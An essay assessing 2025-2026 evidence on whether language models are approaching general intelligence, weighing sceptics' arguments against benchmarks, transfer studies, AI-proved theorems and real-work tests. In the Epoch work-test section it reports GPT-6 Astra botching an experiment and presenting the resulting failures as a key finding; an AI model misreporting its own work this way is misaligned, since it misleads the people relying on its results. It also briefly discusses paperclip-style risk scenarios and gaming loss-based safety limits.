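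The brothers' main worry was generalization. A network has to treat new cases as people would, but any set of examples is compatible with many rules. "Earlier" is a reasonable way to continue "big: small, hot: cold, early:" if the list is no longer about opposites, but people share a sense of which continuation is natural. The brothers expected that a designer would have to build this sense into each network by restricting the answers it could learn, and that such a network would lack the common sense to adapt when the context changed. To acquire a human sense of what is appropriate, a network might need the size and structure of a brain, human needs and emotions, and a body that could get hurt.

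GPT-3 is evidence against much of this. It had no body, and its designers did not choose a class of acceptable answers for each task, but it often generalized from a few examples as a person would. It seems to have learned much of the human sense of relevance from what people had written. It is unclear whether text can supply all of it, and GPT-3's many silly mistakes are some evidence for the brothers' view.

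### What the sceptics expected

In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson in an online course on language models from about 2025, Bergstrom and West made the charge against the models that followed GPT-3. They define the fallacy as the idea that surprisingly large recent progress makes even greater progress in the near future inevitable. This is closer to Bar-Hillel's complaint than to Dreyfus's, since it concerns the pace of progress more than its direction. The inference is certainly bad. But Bergstrom and West also predicted that language models would improve only "somewhat" because their designs have fundamental limits, and that prediction could prove wrong.

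Part of it has failed. They expected serious trouble soon, as companies ran out of human writing and began training models on the output of other models. They compared this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit* over and over until it looks like static. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI admits that the set of code it uses for testing is small, so the exact rate may be unreliable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer collections cut the computation needed to reach the same test scores by a factor of 12, and newer model designs and training methods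 cut it by a factor of 3.7. People have apparently improved at assembling training data faster than the web has deteriorated.

Bergstrom and West's argument is stronger on rare events. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who observed that a self-driving car with millions of miles of training can still crash into an overturned truck, whereas a person taking a first driving lesson will know to stop. The Waymo cars that drove into a closed freeway in 2026 made that sort of mistake, though they are not language models.

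Many researchers shared their doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published the report of its Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research. The panel had asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 per cent of respondents said unlikely or very unlikely. The 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, had volunteered, so they may not represent the field. They also had to decide for themselves what counted as a current approach. Someone could consistently believe that scaling GPT-4 would never produce AGI but that a modest addition to it, two years away, would.

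### Was scaling the path?

Kaplan was the lead author of the first well-known paper on scaling laws for language models, in 2020. In December 2026 he wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and not just more computation, had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, although some of them were the most capable in the world at the time. An outside estimate, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), had put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the computation needed for a given result would fall to a thirty-sixth of today's amount in two years.

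OpenAI's figures fit this, at least up to late 2025. As Mowshowitz points out, loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. Anyone who said in 2020 that AGI required only a bigger GPT-3 would have been wrong about how the next gains came. To this extent, the AAAI respondents were right to doubt scaling alone.

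GPT-3 could still have been a first step. Its successors are still trained first to predict text, and reinforcement learning builds on what they learn that way. The effects of algorithms and scale are also hard to separate. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design that saves about 10 per cent in a small run is four times as efficient in a run a hundred thousand times larger. Without scaling, researchers might have tried such a design and rejected it. Kaplan himself still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

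A sceptic might now say that AGI needs yet another new method, and that nobody knows how long it will take to find. Scott Alexander replied in a 2026 blog essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, that AI companies concentrate on scaling because it still works, and that if it stopped working they would all immediately turn their researchers to finding a replacement. This is a fair point about effort, but nobody knows how much effort the problem needs. Alchemists worked for several centuries without success. On the other hand, reinforcement learning went from a minor refinement of language models to a main source of progress within a few years, so a need for new methods is weak evidence of a long delay.

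### The bearing on AI risk

People who warn that general AI may come soon often cite recent successes, and the first-step fallacy is a good reason to ask how those successes support the forecast. Mitchell's argument weakens that forecast without providing a different one, so it does not justify confidence that AGI is a century off.

Mitchell does go further than this when she discusses the dangers of AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a superintelligent machine that uses up the Earth's resources to make paperclips, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a climate control system that decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell objected that both seem to imagine a machine with superhuman intelligence but no common sense, whereas human intelligence is bound up with emotions, social life and an ordinary understanding of the world. Ngo thought it plausible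 that advanced AI would have such traits too, but he did not find this reassuring. He wrote that sociopaths have them, and that we would not want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence. He seems right, because a machine with excellent common sense would know that people did not want to become paperclips, but that knowledge would not by itself make it care what they wanted.

A system can also be dangerous without being general. One that is very good at breaking into computer networks is a threat even if it cannot drive a car or understand a joke.

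The question of what counts as a step has recently become practical. Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models because he wants AI companies to agree on common limits and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned against basing a limit on loss alone. Companies could alter the measured loss by changing how they train or test. They could also stay below the limit while using reinforcement learning to make their models more capable, which may be a more dangerous way to improve them.

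## Language models in 2026: evidence for and against generality

GPT-3 could do many things, but most of them badly. The models of 2026 do many of them very well, but for the direction objection it matters whether these abilities improve together. If models that improve at mathematics also tend to improve at programming and common sense, there is at least some reason to count progress in mathematics as progress toward general intelligence.

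### Many tests on one scale

Researchers measure models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A benchmark usually stops being useful within a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right, so it is hard to compare an old model with a new one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, deals with this through its Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that

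score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is large if the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1 and equals 0.5 at x = 0, so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only the gap between C and D matters, so they had to choose a zero point. They gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which the model decides which of two things a sentence is about, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

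GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula gives them WinoGrande scores of σ(1.60) = 83 per cent and σ(2.65) = 93 per cent, if we ignore that a guesser would get half the questions right. On a hypothetical harder benchmark, with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50 per cent and GPT-4 would score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.65)) = σ(−3.15), or 4 per cent. The same gap in capability produces a difference of 10 percentage points on WinoGrande and 46 on the harder benchmark.

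One number per model fits the scores rather well. It accounts for 81 per cent of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25. Models from the same company share some of the exceptions. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted at repairing software and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Newer models have similar profiles. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software on the published index, which uses larger numbers. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software, at 167, although its overall score was two points lower than Astra's.

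But abilities can improve together without one causing another to improve. Developers usually train each new model better than the last, and they deliberately include mathematics, code and much else in the training. Similarly, cars from 2020 have better brakes and better radios than cars from 1980, but the better brakes didn't improve the radios.

The scale also has no point that marks general intelligence. Its zero is set by a common-sense quiz, and it has no upper limit. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean toward mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. A model could keep rising on the index just by getting better at the kinds of tasks benchmarks measure, so the index may be accurate without showing progress toward general intelligence.

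The index can't be used to work out how long a task a model can handle in an office. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts its "time horizon" on a set of test tasks, meaning the longest task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons that people had extrapolated from the index with figures from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The index may still be right about tests, because work inside a company is messier than a test.

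### Training on one thing and testing on another

To find out whether one ability helps another, researchers have to change the training in one area and hold everything else fixed. Maggie Huan and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). They took Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained two versions of it further on mathematics alone. One version learned to imitate worked solutions, while the other attempted the problems and received a reward for correct answers. The gains from reward training carried over to other areas, but imitation often made the model worse at things other than mathematics. Huan and colleagues also tested more than twenty existing models that had received extra training in reasoning. Among those that did well in mathematics, most had gains that did not carry over to other areas.

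Training on code also seems to help. Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues, in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), trained small models from scratch with and without code in the training data. Adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and for general knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent, compared with training on text alone.

These experiments are better evidence of transfer than the index is, because they remove the common cause. They count only modestly against the direction objection, because the gains were moderate and depended on the training method, and the researchers measured them mostly on other benchmarks.

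### Hard theorems and easy questions

Simon had expected a computer to prove an important mathematical theorem by 1967, but Dreyfus placed chess, Go and theorems that no mechanical procedure can prove in the same unpromising area. In June 2026, the best model still solved only six or seven of ten research-level problems in one test (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*).

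AI solved much harder problems that autumn. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the best solution to many kinds of problem. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was proved using AI. Simon's predicted date was almost sixty years too early, unless one counts the four-colour theorem of 1976, for which mathematicians used a computer to check a long list of cases. Dreyfus's pessimism about mathematics was wrong, as it had been about chess.

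The mathematics is more relevant to general intelligence than Deep Blue's chess was, because general-purpose models can do it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had already helped to solve open ones. It also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments in which the player must work out what to do. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra beat the human standard for efficient play on 96 per cent of the levels. Definitions of general intelligence often require an ability to handle new tasks, and the ARC-AGI-3 results are fairly direct evidence of that ability. But both tests, like the tasks that AlphaGo's successors mastered, leave out work in which success is hard to define.

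The same generation of models makes mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, in 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

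The five best of 18 models got between 96 and 98 per cent right on a single try, and there was no family on which they always failed. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the versions in a family, the five averaged 85.8 per cent. The best of them reached 92.4 per cent. Faisal (2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

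Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ = 89 per cent of the time. The lower figure matters to anyone who wants to leave the model unsupervised, but it is not evidence of a further weakness. The questions are also a biased sample. A family was included only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got its original question wrong, so the results don't measure how often models fail at easy questions in general.

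Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. Mitchell had named common sense as the great obstacle, but only four of the 136 families test common sense about the physical world, so the exam is weak evidence about that obstacle either way.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents, models that can use software and take many steps on their own, on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with what a paid professional delivered. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

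When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. About eight months later Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8. Some of that rise came from giving the models a better setup. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a virtual computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours for each project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for GPT-6 Astra.

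This counts against the distance objection, because AI took its whole history to reach 2.5 per cent and then rose to 41.3 per cent in thirteen months. Progress on the remaining projects may be slower, as Bar-Hillel would have expected, but so far the later steps have not taken longer than the first. The index is also evidence for generality, since nobody designs a separate agent for each kind of project. However, freelance projects come with a written brief and end with something the client can inspect, and a good deal of other work is less clearly defined.

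Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, in five areas ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee, and had one attempt at each task without help. In October the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the work is 65 per cent automated, because the models may have met the easier requirements and a manager would have rejected or sent back every result.

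GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but designed a chart so crowded that its point was hard to see, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the November round, again no model met the standard for an employee on any task. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The result slightly understates what models can do, because Hong and colleagues had already dropped the task of making a basic chart after Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable one on most first attempts. Epoch now partly automates that task.

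The November results are also a good check on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 did much better at Epoch's own work, averaging 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra's 65 per cent.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California, San Diego, argued in a *Nature* commentary that language models already have general intelligence. They define it as a wide enough range of abilities, with enough depth in each, judged by the standard of ordinary people. They do not require a machine to be perfect or to do every task, since no person is good at everything, and they do not require it to think as people do. By this definition a model can be generally intelligent and still make simple mistakes, such as miscounting mugs.

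I think this is right about isolated mistakes, but it makes a lot depend on which abilities one lists.

An ordinary adult can't prove theorems but can usually learn an office job within a few months. The models tested at Epoch could not yet do such a job unaided. The business professor Ethan Mollick settled on calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

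In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and deny that it can be reduced to a single scale. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people. If so, a system could make silly mistakes and still have general intelligence, and a brilliant result in one area would not show that it has abilities in others. The second point is close to Dreyfus's objection to treating intelligence as a continuum. But the good fit of the Epoch index suggests that a single scale is a better approximation than they allow, at least for benchmarks.

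Mitchell returned to the subject in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She wrote that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people, but not in AI. One of her examples is an arithmetic problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis, then 58, then twice 44, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". Adding irrelevant remarks like this made several models do much worse.

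Her claim is compatible with the Epoch index, because the index averages over whole benchmarks, while she is talking about neighbouring questions. A model can be predictably good at arithmetic overall and still fail unpredictably on particular sums. Such failures still occur, as she says, but they have become rarer in the best models. In Humanity's First Exam, the gap between what a model could do at least some of the time and what it did consistently was 80.1 points for the least reliable of the 18 models and 7.6 for the most reliable.

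Mitchell neither repeats nor withdraws her charge that GPT-3's admirers committed the first-step fallacy, but she still objects to inferences of that kind. She recalls Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any human work within twenty years, and compares it to a January 2026 prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that models might do everything software engineers do within six to twelve months. She argues that such forecasts rely on benchmarks, and that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Epoch's results support her argument more than the rapid rise of the Remote Labor Index does.

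Her standard in the essay is human intelligence, but she does not define general intelligence. She ties human intelligence to having a body, seeking out information and caring about the consequences of one's actions. If this were the definition, a machine could do every job in an office and still lack general intelligence, so work tests could not show whether a machine has it.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect people and organisations to determine how quickly it has effects. They are less interested in whether it is generally intelligent. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold would bring sudden economic effects. The 2026 paper does, however, describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks, where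 someone can check the answer, and on open-ended ones.

One plausible reason for this gap is that reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it is much easier to reward a correct proof than a wise choice of research topic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes further evidence from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

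It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The best score on the freelance projects, which human evaluators judge, rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. At Epoch, the leading score rose from 65 to 82 per cent between the October and November rounds. Showing that open-ended work is falling further behind would require measuring both kinds of task on one scale. The Epoch index doesn't provide such a scale because most of its benchmarks test verifiable tasks.

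The crowded chart and the botched experiment fit Dreyfus's claim that programs lack a sense of what is essential. But he thought a digital computer could not have this sense at all, whereas a model that meets four fifths of an employer's requirements must often be able to tell what matters.
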